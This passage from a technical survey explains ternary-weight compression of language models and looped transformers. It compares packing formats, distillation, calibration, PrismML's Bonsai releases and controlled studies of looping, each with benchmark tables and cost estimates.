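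Wu and colleagues noticed that this kind of training pushes many master weights close to the switching points. They think this helps because small updates can then change the model. In their work on 4-bit training, AMD's engineers treated weights that keep flipping as a source of noise and moved them away from the switching points. Both may be right, since weights have to be able to switch, but switching back and forth doesn't improve the model.

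### From 1.58 bits to a file

Computers store whole bits, so a single ternary weight needs two, which wastes one of the four codes. Packing several weights together wastes less. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into the 256 values of a byte, or 1.6 bits per weight. Most current models put weights in groups of 128, which is not a multiple of five. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) points out that each group therefore takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. Each group also needs a 16-bit scale, which adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight.

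| Packing | Bits per weight, without scales | With scales | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for equally common values | 1.585 | 1.71 | 5.8 GB |
| Five weights per byte | 1.625 | 1.75 | 5.9 GB |
| Two bits each | 2 | 2.125 | 7.2 GB |

The same model takes 54 GB in 16 bits and about 15 GB in NVFP4. BitNet uses one scale for a whole matrix, which avoids nearly all of the overhead for scales but gives a coarser fit.

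### Training in ternary from the start

Microsoft researchers trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2-billion-weight model, with ternary weights from the start on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, the same as for an ordinary model of that size. The model was competitive with the best full-precision models of up to 2 billion weights.

The other from-scratch models are also fairly small. The TriLM suite has nine models, with 99 million to 3.9 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. The same line of work led to a later suite, TriTera. Among the 29 ternary models that Georganas and colleagues examined, the largest they describe as trained from scratch has 8 billion weights. Training a large model this way is risky because the developer pays for the full pretraining run before learning how much the format reduces quality. Most recent work therefore starts from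 a finished model.

### Distillation from a full-precision teacher

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. A teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, which is much more information per example. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

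KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. Here it comes to about 0.085, and it falls to zero only when all three probabilities agree. If the first token is the correct one, ordinary training merely pushes its probability up. Distillation also teaches the student that the second is twice as likely as the third.

For a ternary student, the natural teacher is the same model before rounding. Wu and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a three-stage method called BitDistill on this idea:

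1. They insert extra normalization layers before the output of each attention and feed-forward block, because activations in ternary models tend to grow out of control.
2. They continue pretraining in ternary on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, a quarter of one per cent of what BitNet b1.58 2B4T used.
3. They fine-tune the model on one particular task, with a full-precision model that they have already fine-tuned on that task as the teacher.

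The last stage minimizes a sum of three losses:

L = L(answers) + λ × L(outputs) + γ × L(attention)

L(answers) is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. L(outputs) is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's output probabilities, after a temperature of 5 has flattened both so that unlikely tokens count for more. For L(attention), the method computes how similar each token's internal vectors are to every other token's in each model, then compares the two patterns. Wu and colleagues do this at a single layer, which worked better than matching all layers. The weights λ and γ are 10 and 100,000 for classification, and 1 and 1,000 for summarization.

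They tested the method on Qwen3 models, from Alibaba's open family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. These are the accuracies on MNLI, in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Ternary, fine-tuned directly | 74.1% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Ternary, BitDistill | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.4% |

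Direct fine-tuning loses about 14 points on the smallest model and 15 on the largest, while BitDistill loses almost none. On news summaries, BitDistill averaged 27.4, against 27.6 for full precision. The smallest model generated 1,135 tokens per second on a processor with 16 threads, up from 427. Its reported memory use fell from 1.2 GB to 0.11 GB, but that is about the theoretical minimum for 0.6 billion weights, so a real file would probably be somewhat larger.

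Either pretraining or distillation alone recovers most of the loss. With only the extra normalization layers, the 0.6-billion-weight model reached 76.3%. It reached 86.7% when the 10 billion tokens of pretraining were added, 88.0% when distillation was added instead, and 88.2% with both. Wu and colleagues introduced the pretraining to help larger models but tested these combinations only on the smallest.

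These results do not carry over to a general assistant, because each ternary model does only one task, and keeping the ability to classify sentences is much easier than keeping everything a chatbot can do. The classification tasks barely need a large model. On MNLI, the full-precision version with 0.6 billion weights scores only 3.5 points below the one with 4 billion.

### Calibrating a finished model

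The approach that takes the least compute needs no training in the usual sense. *CAT-Q* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Intel, converts an already trained model using 512 samples of web text, about a million tokens in total. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a shift, a scale and a threshold for each group of 128, which together determine which weights become -1, 0 or +1. These values are learned so that the output of several neighbouring layers matches that of the original, which makes the method a small-scale form of distillation.

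A hard threshold gives no useful gradient, so CAT-Q starts with a smooth curve and gradually sharpens it:

f(w) = [tanh(s(w − Δ)) + tanh(s(w + Δ))] ÷ [2 tanh(s)]

Here w is the rescaled weight, Δ the threshold and s the sharpness. With a threshold of 0.5 and a sharpness of 1, the curve hardly changes the weights, turning 0.4 into 0.405 and 0.6 into 0.591. At the final sharpness of 30, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.002 and a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.998. The last fifth of the calibration uses true ternary values.

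Wang and colleagues converted models with 14 to 235 billion weights in 8 to 60 hours on eight A100 chips, which is at most 480 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is under $1,000. They tested the results on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science:

| Model | Original | Ternary | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.4% | 51.0% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3% | 57.1% | 11.2 |
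| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 61.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.0% | 65.9% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.4% | 71.2% | 5.2 |
| Llama2-70B | 76.5% | 72.7% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, mixture of experts | 79.6% | 69.1% | 10.5 |

Larger dense models lose less when converted to ternary weights, but mixture-of-experts models lose about 10 points at every size. The ternary version of the 235-billion-weight model scores below the original 8-billion-weight model. The percentage of the score retained understates the losses, because random guessing would score about 35% on these tests. Qwen3-8B keeps 86% of its score but only 73% of its lead over random guessing.

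For models of up to 8 billion weights, Wang and colleagues report better scores than BitNet models of similar size trained on 100 billion tokens, and describe this as a 100,000-fold reduction in training tokens. That number is misleading as a measure of the total training required, because it leaves out the tokens Alibaba used to train the Qwen3 models being converted. The comparison also omits BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which was trained on 40 times as much text as the BitNet models included.

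Losses are much larger on harder tasks. In a pilot test on mathematics and coding, the average score fell from 73.9% to 3.4%, and the ternary model solved no problems in three of the five benchmarks. An improved version, CAT-Q+, reached 45.6% by changing only how it generates calibration text. The choice of text is therefore a large part of the problem, probably because ordinary web pages rarely exercise the abilities that long calculations need. Doubling the sample to 1,024 raised the multiple-choice average by 1.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Llama2-7B, with no sign yet of levelling off, so more text may help too.

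### Bonsai

The strongest public ternary models come from PrismML, a company that grew out of a research team at Caltech. It released its first ones in April 2026, with up to 8 billion weights. In July, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) introduced a 5.9 GB ternary version of Qwen3.6 27B and a 3.9 GB binary version, whose weights take only the values -1 and +1. On the company's 15 benchmarks, the ternary model kept 95% of the original's average score and the binary model kept 90%. Scores fell least in mathematics (from 95.3 to 93.4 for the ternary model) and more in tool use (from 80.0 to 74.0) and vision (from 72.6 to 65.2).

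Ordinary rounding of the same base model to about 2 bits does much worse, and a quick test can miss the damage. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that one such build scored 88.9 on a broad knowledge test but only 57.5 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where ternary Bonsai scored between 87.5 and 90.8.

Bonsai 2 27B followed in September, based on the newer Qwen3.8 27B. According to PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, it averages 83.9 against 85.4 for the original, so it retains 98.2% of the score, which the company called practically "lossless". PrismML presents this as an improvement from 95%, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because it also changed the benchmarks and the base model. The compressed model slightly beat the uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B, which averaged 83.6 on the same tests, so the newer base model had made up for the loss from compression.

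Two months later, PrismML published results that put the 98.2% in a different light. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* compares three models, mostly on tasks that need many steps:

| Test | Kind of task | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| AppWorld | operating apps | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real projects | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
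| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | working at a command line | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| τ³-Bench | conversations with tool use | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | short programming problems | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 kept 96% of the original model's score on short programming problems, 55% on AppWorld and 0% on DeepSWE. The agent category in the September average contained only two tool-use benchmarks, on which the loss was small. This is the clearest case so far of the danger in long outputs, where small errors accumulate. The model sometimes fell into repetitive loops.

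Bonsai 2.5 recovers most of the loss with the same base model, format and size. Three values per weight are evidently enough to store these skills, and the earlier failure came mainly from how PrismML trained the model. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because PrismML gave Bonsai 2.5 extra training for agent tasks that the full-precision original did not get. Bonsai 2.5 beats the original on τ³-Bench, which suggests that some of its score comes from this training. The loss from ternary weights would probably be larger when measured against a full-precision model with the same training.

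PrismML has published Bonsai's weights and their format, which uses ternary values throughout the language network and a 16-bit scale for each group of 128 weights. Its announcements mostly report scores and refer to whitepapers for the compression method. Georganas and colleagues classify Bonsai as quantization-aware training, which would explain why it does so much better than models quantized by calibration.

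Tests of Bonsai 2.5 by people outside PrismML are still informal. KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026), a German news report from two days after the release, found no independent measurement of PrismML's benchmark scores and collected users' experiences instead. In one user's test of eight long agent tasks, Bonsai 2.5 solved five, as many as Bonsai 2, but took 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. Another user asked for a simple loan calculator and got an unusable result. The eight-task test doesn't confirm the large gains PrismML reports, but it is too small to contradict them.

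### A smaller model in a file of the same size

Comparing a ternary model with the model it was compressed from shows how much capability was lost, but someone with 6 GB to spare is choosing between a large ternary model and a smaller ordinary one at 4 bits.

For calibrated models, the results from CAT-Q favour the smaller model. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B at 2.32 GB in a common 4-bit format and 1.01 GB in ternary, a ratio of 2.3. A 4-bit model of equal file size therefore has a bit less than half as many weights, which happens to fit two pairs in the Qwen3 family:

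| Approximate file size | Ternary model | Score | Smaller model | Score before 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | Qwen3-4B | 57.1% | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.4% |
| 8 GB | Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | Qwen3-14B | 75.0% |

Rounding to 4 bits would have to lower the smaller models' scores by about 4 points to close the gap, and it probably lowers them by less. The smaller model also needs less than half the arithmetic.

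Training a model for the format seems to reverse this result. Georganas and colleagues cite an earlier study, ParetoQ, which trained models at several precisions and found that ternary and 2-bit weights gave better accuracy for a given size than 4-bit weights. Older work, which rounded the weights of finished models, had found 4 bits best. Whether ternary weights are worth using therefore depends mostly on how the developer produced them.

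The fair comparison for Bonsai is a 4-bit model with about 10 billion weights. A user in *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, suggested a 9-billion-weight Qwen model. PrismML's charts compare Bonsai only with models in the same parameter class, so they don't show whether it would beat a smaller 4-bit model. To match Bonsai 2, the smaller model would have to come within 1.5 points of Qwen3.8 27B on PrismML's benchmarks, which seems unlikely at about a third of the size. On DeepSWE, however, Bonsai 2 solved no tasks, so a model that solved even one would have beaten it. Bonsai 2.5 is much less likely to be beaten this way, but a direct comparison on long tasks would be more convincing than any retention figure.

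The software also affects which models count as equal in size. KIberblick lists three files for Bonsai 2.5, of 5.99, 7.25 and 7.67 GB. At the time of its report, the smallest file needed PrismML's own version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and the standard version could run only the largest. A 4-bit model as large as that file can have about 13 billion weights.

### Why ternary arithmetic rarely saves time

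Present GPUs gain little from replacing multiplication with addition. Their matrix units multiply and add in one operation, so avoiding the multiplication saves no time. The units work in formats such as 16-bit or 8-bit and have no ternary mode, so the software has to expand the packed weights to a format the chip supports, as it does with 4-bit weights on chips without 4-bit arithmetic. The Intel GPU code by Georganas and colleagues does this too, with 16-bit numbers.

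PrismML's own speeds are consistent with this. On an H100, Bonsai 2.5 processes a prompt at 3,200 tokens per second, while the chip's 16-bit arithmetic would allow over 18,000 for a model of this size. If ternary weights sped up the arithmetic, the gain should appear in prompt processing.

Ternary weights speed up generation for a single user because the chip has less data to read, but the speedup is smaller than the reduction in file size. Bonsai 2 generates 46.8 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max. Memory bandwidth on the fastest version of that chip limits a 5.9 GB model to about 104 tokens per second and the 16-bit original to about 11. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on a consumer GPU, the ternary version used half the memory of the 4-bit version and ran 1.4 times as fast. On a CPU, it used less than half the memory and ran 1.9 times as fast.

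Skipping the zeros has the same difficulty. Georganas and colleagues describe an earlier method that stored only the non-zero weights and replaced multiplication with addition and subtraction. On ordinary processors, the method made prompt reading 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast but slowed down generation for a single user. It beat NVIDIA's standard GPU library only when 75% to 88% of the weights were zero, while in real models 30% to 51% are. Irregular gaps are awkward for chips that work on large, regular blocks.

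Lookup tables work better on ordinary processors. Two inputs a and b with ternary weights can produce only nine sums, such as a + b, a − b or 0. The program calculates all nine once and looks up the right one for each row of the weight matrix. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses tables like this to run ternary models exactly, with weights packed into less than 2 bits each.

New hardware could capture more of the saving. *TENET* (2025) proposes a chip that unpacks five weights per byte as they arrive from memory, without extra delay. *Three Birds, One Stone* describes a design that packs 64 weights and their scale data into one 16-byte block, so the chip need not fetch the scales separately. Until such chips are on sale, ternary weights mainly save memory and memory traffic.

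### Tighter packing

The limit of 1.585 bits holds only if the three values are equally common, and they usually aren't. In the 29 models that Georganas and colleagues examined, between 29.7% and 51.5% of the weights were zero. Their format, BITCOS, stores one bit per weight to show whether it is non-zero, and a second bit for the sign only where it is. The example weights 1, 0, 1, -1 take four bits for the pattern 1011 and three for the signs, seven in all. If z is the share of zeros, the cost is:

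bits per weight = 2 − z

BITCOS takes less space than packing five weights per byte, which uses 1.625 bits per weight, when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero, as in 26 of the 29 models. The sparsest, a version of Qwen3-1.7B made with CAT-Q, needs 1.485 bits per weight, or 1.61 with scales. The first Bonsai 27B has the fewest zeros, and for it BITCOS takes slightly more space than five weights per byte, though still less than 2 bits per weight. Unpacking restores the exact weights, so the format doesn't reduce quality.

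Georganas and colleagues timed seven models on Intel hardware, with one user and 256 tokens of output. Compared with the best available 2-bit code, BITCOS generated tokens up to 1.27 times as fast on a discrete graphics card and up to 1.18 times as fast on a server processor. It was slower for every model on an eight-core laptop processor, where each core has plenty of memory bandwidth. Speed there depends mainly on unpacking the weights, which is faster with the simpler 2-bit format.

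In some of these tests, well-written code made a bigger difference than packing. Intel's code ran 1.46 to 2.12 times as fast as PrismML's version of llama.cpp on the graphics card, although both used the same models and 2 bits per weight.

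## Looped transformers: how they work and what controlled experiments show

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, using the same weights every time. Looping does more arithmetic with each stored weight, unlike ternary methods, which store each weight in fewer bits. A looped model can therefore be deeper than its file size suggests, and the extra depth seems to help most with problems that take several steps. But every pass takes time and computation, and much of the disagreement about looping comes from comparisons that don't account for this.

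### Running the same layers again

Most recent designs have three parts, which Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, call the prelude, the recurrent unit and the coda:

1. The opening layers run once and turn the text into an internal representation, e.
2. The middle block runs several times. Each pass takes e and the previous pass's result, h, and computes a new h. Before the first pass, h is just random numbers.
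3. The closing layers run once and turn the final h into a probability for each possible next token.

Suppose a model has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times. Each token then goes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layer applications, twice as many as in an ordinary 24-layer model, while the number of stored weights stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) keeps the standard cost estimates but puts an "unrolled" weight count into them:

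- unrolled weights = weights used once + passes × weights in the loop
- training FLOP ≈ 6 × unrolled weights × training tokens
- FLOP per generated token ≈ 2 × unrolled weights

If every layer had 100 million weights, this model would store 2.4 billion and need 9.6 billion FLOP per token instead of 4.8 billion.

The KV cache grows too. In a plain looped model, each pass produces its own keys and values, so a 24-layer model run twice stores 48 sets per token instead of 24. Compared with an ordinary 48-layer model, it has half the weights but needs the same amount of computation and the same size of cache. The memory saved on weights therefore matters most on a phone or laptop with one user, since in a data centre with many users and long texts, the caches can take up more memory than the weights.

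Looping slows generation because the passes run one after another. The looped block is usually too large to stay in on-chip memory, so the chip fetches its weights again for every pass. Looping therefore reduces the memory needed to store the weights, but not the memory traffic, compared with an ordinary model of the same unrolled depth. In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed small models of about 113 million weights on one GPU with one user. Reading a 4,096-token prompt and generating 64 tokens took 1.00 seconds with an ordinary model and 1.97 seconds with one that ran all its layers twice.

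### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied one shared block repeatedly. Interest revived in 2025 with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Jonas Geiping's group trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers. The group randomly varied the number of passes through the looped layers during training so that users could later choose how many to run.

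Ouro, from a team led by Rui-Jie Zhu, followed the same year. It has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and normally runs its whole stack of layers four times. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) describes looped models trained on that much text as competitive with ordinary models several times larger. But with four passes, the 2.6-billion-weight version takes about as much arithmetic to run as an ordinary model four times its size.

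Ouro can also learn when to stop. After each pass, a small gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, and the third is the last, the overall probabilities of stopping at each pass are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. During training, the loss from each pass is weighted by these probabilities, so losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5 add up to 0.6 + 1.04 + 1.0 = 2.64. The gate could settle on the same pass for every token, so the training objective also rewards a spread of stopping points, as *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) explains. In use, the model can stop once the accumulated probability passes a chosen threshold. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that the gate can still collapse early in training, and that raising the learning rate gradually at the start prevents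 this.

The Ouro team also used invented facts to test what the extra passes add. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per weight, but the looped models were better at combining facts, for example to answer a question that needs two lookups. This is expected, since a second pass adds steps of computation but no storage.

Later results mostly agree. *Closing the Loop* compared a looped model with an ordinary one that had 2.7 times as many weights and needed the same computation per generated token. The looped model scored within about a point of the larger one on mathematics and reading comprehension, but the larger model led on knowledge and common sense. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a study in which looping raised a model's mathematics score by 22 per cent, while extra memory slots, which added about 10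 million weights, helped with knowledge.

### Comparisons at equal numbers of weights

Looping wins easily when the rival has the same number of weights and the same training data. Prairie and colleagues took a well-tuned ordinary transformer, looped its middle third eight times on average, and trained both versions at four sizes. Core is an average over many benchmarks:

| Weights | Core, ordinary | Core, looped | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped |
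|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 13.0 | 14.0 | 21.48 | 19.06 |
| 370 million | 17.5 | 20.0 | 15.79 | 14.49 |
| 770 million | 22.4 | 25.1 | 13.08 | 12.49 |
| 1.3 billion | 25.5 | 28.4 | 11.95 | 11.42 |

The looped model with 770 million weights nearly matches the ordinary one with 1.3 billion. Looping closed 2.65 points of the 3.03-point gap between ordinary models of these two sizes, or 87.5%. Prairie and colleagues inaccurately describe this as up to 87.5% of the quality of a transformer twice the size.

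Running the middle third of the layers eight times multiplies the number of layer applications by 3⅓. Prairie and colleagues saved some training computation by backpropagating through only the last four repetitions (truncated backpropagation). Training still takes about 2.4 times as much computation per token as for an ordinary model of the same size. The ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights takes only about 1.7 times as much as the one with 770 million, and it scores slightly higher than the looped model. In this comparison, the larger ordinary model is the better choice for someone short of training computation, though the looped model suits someone short of memory.

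### Comparisons at equal training computation

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran what is probably the cleanest test of plain looping at equal computation. All their models had 20 layer applications. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a middle block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that ran 2, 4 or 8 times. At the same width, all of them needed about the same arithmetic per token. The results of 116 training runs fitted a scaling law in which looped weights count for more than ordinary ones:

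effective weights = weights used once + r^0.46 × weights in the loop

Here r is the number of passes. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block helps as much as adding new layers, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it doesn't help at all. At four passes, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so four looped layers are equivalent to 7.6 ordinary ones but require as much arithmetic as 16. By this estimate, a looped model with 410 million weights and four passes performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

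The looped models always had higher loss at equal computation. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. Two much larger models, trained with about 20 times the computation of the biggest runs in the main experiment, still had a gap of 0.061 with four passes. There was therefore no sign that scale would close the gap.

But the exponent depends on the design. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry several parallel versions of the internal state from one pass to the next and mix them. With this change, the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. The ordinary model kept its usual connections and might have gained from better ones too, though probably less.

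The Hyperloop design of Zeitoun and colleagues also mixes parallel streams between passes, with mixing weights that depend on the input. This explains how it could beat an ordinary transformer of equal depth while storing half as many weights, even though their plain looped model had slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary one. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) likewise changes how information travels between passes. At three sizes, its models stored 40% to 56% as many weights as ordinary ones of the same depth, and their loss was 0.005 to 0.039 lower. At equal depth, then, plain looped models tend to perform slightly worse than ordinary transformers, but improving how information travels between passes can make them slightly better, and both kinds of looped model store far fewer weights.

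Prairie and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at equal training computation, but with the number of weights fixed, so the ordinary model could only use extra computation to train on more data. For models with 140 million weights, the best number of passes rose from 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10 at 6.4 × 10¹⁹. In their scaling law, the best number of passes grows as computation to the power 0.40 and the best number of tokens as computation to the power 0.78. The ordinary model scored slightly better on Core at the smallest budget (7.9 against 7.6), but the looped model scored better at the largest (16.2 against 15.0).

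This law is useful to a developer who must fit a model into a phone and has computation to spare, but it does not show that looping beats a larger ordinary model. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing a two-pass looped model with an ordinary model of the best size for its training budget. The looped model reached a lower loss with 27% fewer weights and 8% more computation, which is a good trade if memory is scarce.

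### Giving the weights back

A looped model has fewer weights than an ordinary model of the same depth and width, so a worse result may come from the missing weights rather than from looping. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this problem by using mixture-of-experts models, in which developers can add weights without adding much arithmetic. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the layers are narrower, and extra experts make up for the lost weights. In one pairing of an ordinary and a looped model, the internal width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 while the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. Computation per token, total weights and KV cache all stayed within about 4% of the ordinary model's.

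The looped models did better at every size, up to 54 billion weights. According to the fitted scaling laws, they reached the same loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, and with 14.7% to 18.0% less at 10²¹. These savings correspond to training efficiency multipliers of 1.07 to 1.22. The looped models also scored higher in 83 of 96 comparisons on a broad set of benchmarks, and their lead was larger than expected from the difference in loss.

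This is the best evidence that looping itself helps, but the size of the benefit at the frontier is uncertain. For the sparsest models, the 95% interval for the benefit is 8% to 25% at 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, which is beyond the range of the experiments, the interval's lower end is zero. Training even a small model like Llama 3 8B took about 700 times 10²¹ FLOP. The looped models also run 50% more layers in sequence, so they may be slower for the same amount of arithmetic.

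*SMELT* also cites an earlier study in which looped mixture-of-experts models performed worse than unlooped ones that used the same amount of computation. The study did not match the number of stored weights, which seems to account for a large part of the difference.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their Loopie models, which are also mixtures of experts, consistently beat ordinary transformers given the same training computation. Loopie repeats each layer before moving on to the next. *SMELT*, which appears to describe the same work, compares models with 6 and 20 billion weights to baselines given the same training time rather than the same FLOP, and reports that two passes worked best. Equal training time is a good practical standard because it includes the slowdown from running more layers in sequence, but the result depends on the hardware and on how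 well the developers optimized each version.

### Mixture-of-Loops and its 1.7-fold gain

These comparisons are easy to mix up, as a claim from November 2026 shows. Zhu and colleagues, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, ByteDance and the University of Toronto, report a 1.7-fold gain in "token efficiency" for a model with 700 million weights. Their recommended design, U-MoLT, needed 233 billion training tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 400 billion. The ordinary model used the recipe of OLMo 3, an open language model.

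U-MoLT's gain is in data rather than computation. In the versions with 113 million weights, two passes doubled the training FLOP, and each training step took about 980 milliseconds instead of 494. If training computation also doubles at 700 million weights, training on 233 billion tokens with two passes takes as much computation as training on 466 billion with one, or 16% more than the ordinary run. This estimate slightly understates U-MoLT's efficiency, because its learning rate had not finished falling at 233 billion tokens, and a run planned to end there would probably have done better. The multiplier for training computation is therefore probably close to 1. A 1.7-fold saving in data would still be valuable for languages or subjects with little text.

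After the full 400 billion tokens, U-MoLT was ahead at all three sizes:

| Model | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, U-MoLT | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, U-MoLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million weights | 56.6% | 59.1% | 15.64 | 14.86 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 61.2% | 62.6% | 13.86 | 13.15 |
| 3 billion, mixture of experts | 60.1% | 62.2% | 13.99 | 13.24 |

In an ordinary looped model, each pass for a token needs the previous pass's result for that same token. In U-MoLT, each pass starts again from the token itself and reads the keys and values that the previous pass stored for earlier tokens. This speeds up generation because the cache already contains the results of looping over the earlier text, so a new token needs only one pass through the layers. Only the first half of the layers loops, and the second half uses their output to make the prediction.

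In the timing test with 113 million weights, this brought the total down to 0.997 seconds, close to the ordinary model's 1.001. Loss was almost the same as with both passes for every token. If this holds for larger models, developers could use extra computation once, in training, to get a better model that costs about the same to run. But Zhu and colleagues tested the faster method's quality only on the small models, with 7,168 predicted tokens. The scores in the table come from running both passes.

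### How many passes, and which layers

In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, a Meta study, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion weights and up to 32 passes. Looping all the layers generally gave the best quality for a given number of weights, while looping only a middle block gave the best quality for a given amount of training computation. Each extra pass helped less than the one before. In the two smallest sizes, the only ones run with 32 passes, quality eventually fell and some runs became unstable.

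At equal computation, a small number of passes works best. *SMELT* compared one to four passes, making the model narrower with each added pass to keep computation equal. The loss was 1.945 with one pass, 1.926 with two, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four.

Running more passes in use than in training does not help much either. Prairie and colleagues found that the benefit levels off near the average number of passes in training:

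loss after T passes = floor + Z × e^(−z × T ÷ μ)

Here μ is the average number of passes in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. A model trained with 8 passes gains little from running 16. Users therefore can't keep improving a looped language model's reasoning by running more passes, at least with this kind of training.

One explanation for the diminishing returns is that the same weights have to perform a different computation on each pass. Ekbote and colleagues gave each pass its own small correction to the shared weights, which increased the number of weights by 1.1% to 4.3%. The corrections made little difference with two passes but a clear difference with four or eight. An ordinary model with twice as many layers still did better for about the same training computation.

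### Keeping the loop stable

Repeating a block can also make the numbers inside it grow out of control, which ruins training. Prairie and colleagues wrote one pass of the loop as

new h = A × h + B × e + R(h, e)

where A controls how much of the old state carries over, B controls how much of the input enters, and R stands for everything the transformer layers do. If R is left out and A is a single number, the problem is easy to see. With A = 1.1, the old state grows 2.1-fold in 8 passes and 21-fold in 32. With A = 0.9, it fades, and h settles at a fixed value.

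In a real model A is a matrix, and the condition is that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, stays below 1. Earlier designs either fixed the radius at exactly 1 or left it free. Parcae gives each component of h its own carry-over factor,

A = e^(−Δ × e^a)

where a is a learned number and Δ a learned positive step size. The factor is always between 0 and 1, whatever values training finds. In a test at five learning rates, a plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, and Parcae at all five.

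The condition is not a guarantee, because the calculation leaves out R, which contains the whole transformer. The experiments still support it, since the failed runs learned a radius of 1 or more and the successful runs stayed below 1. Prairie and colleagues also had to normalize e to prevent sudden jumps in loss late in training.

### When later passes undo earlier ones

Even when a loop is stable, running it longer can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied this with very hard Sudoku puzzles. They ran TRM, an earlier looped puzzle solver, for much longer than usual and recorded its answer along the way. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Of the cells that were right at the halfway point, 20.9% turned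 wrong at least once afterwards. Of the puzzles TRM solved, 19.7% were wrong again 36 updates after it first solved them.

TRM replaces the old state completely with each new result, so one bad pass can erase a good answer. Li and colleagues' alternative, InfiLoop, moves the state only part of the way:

new state = old state + γ × (new result − old state)

A learned scoring rule gives each new result a weight, and γ is that weight divided by the sum of itself and the discounted weights of all earlier results. If the discounted earlier weights add up to 9 and the new result gets a weight of 1, γ is 0.1 and the state moves a tenth of the way toward the new result. If the new result gets 9, the state moves halfway. Over the same number of layers, InfiLoop rose to 90.9%, and only 2.4% of its correct cells later turned wrong. It kept every solution it had found, and its best accuracy was 97.9%.

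These models have 7 million weights and train on one kind of puzzle, where every cell has a definite right answer. The results show that the way passes connect can cause the decline, but not how large the problem is in language models. *LoopMTP* (Shomali, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in looped language models and gives each pass its own target. It trains the first pass to produce something close to the next token, the second something close to the token after that, and so on. Training remained stable with up to 15 passes, and average accuracy rose by up to 8.1% relative to a model without loops. That baseline did less computation, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from the new targets.

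### Reducing the cost of the passes

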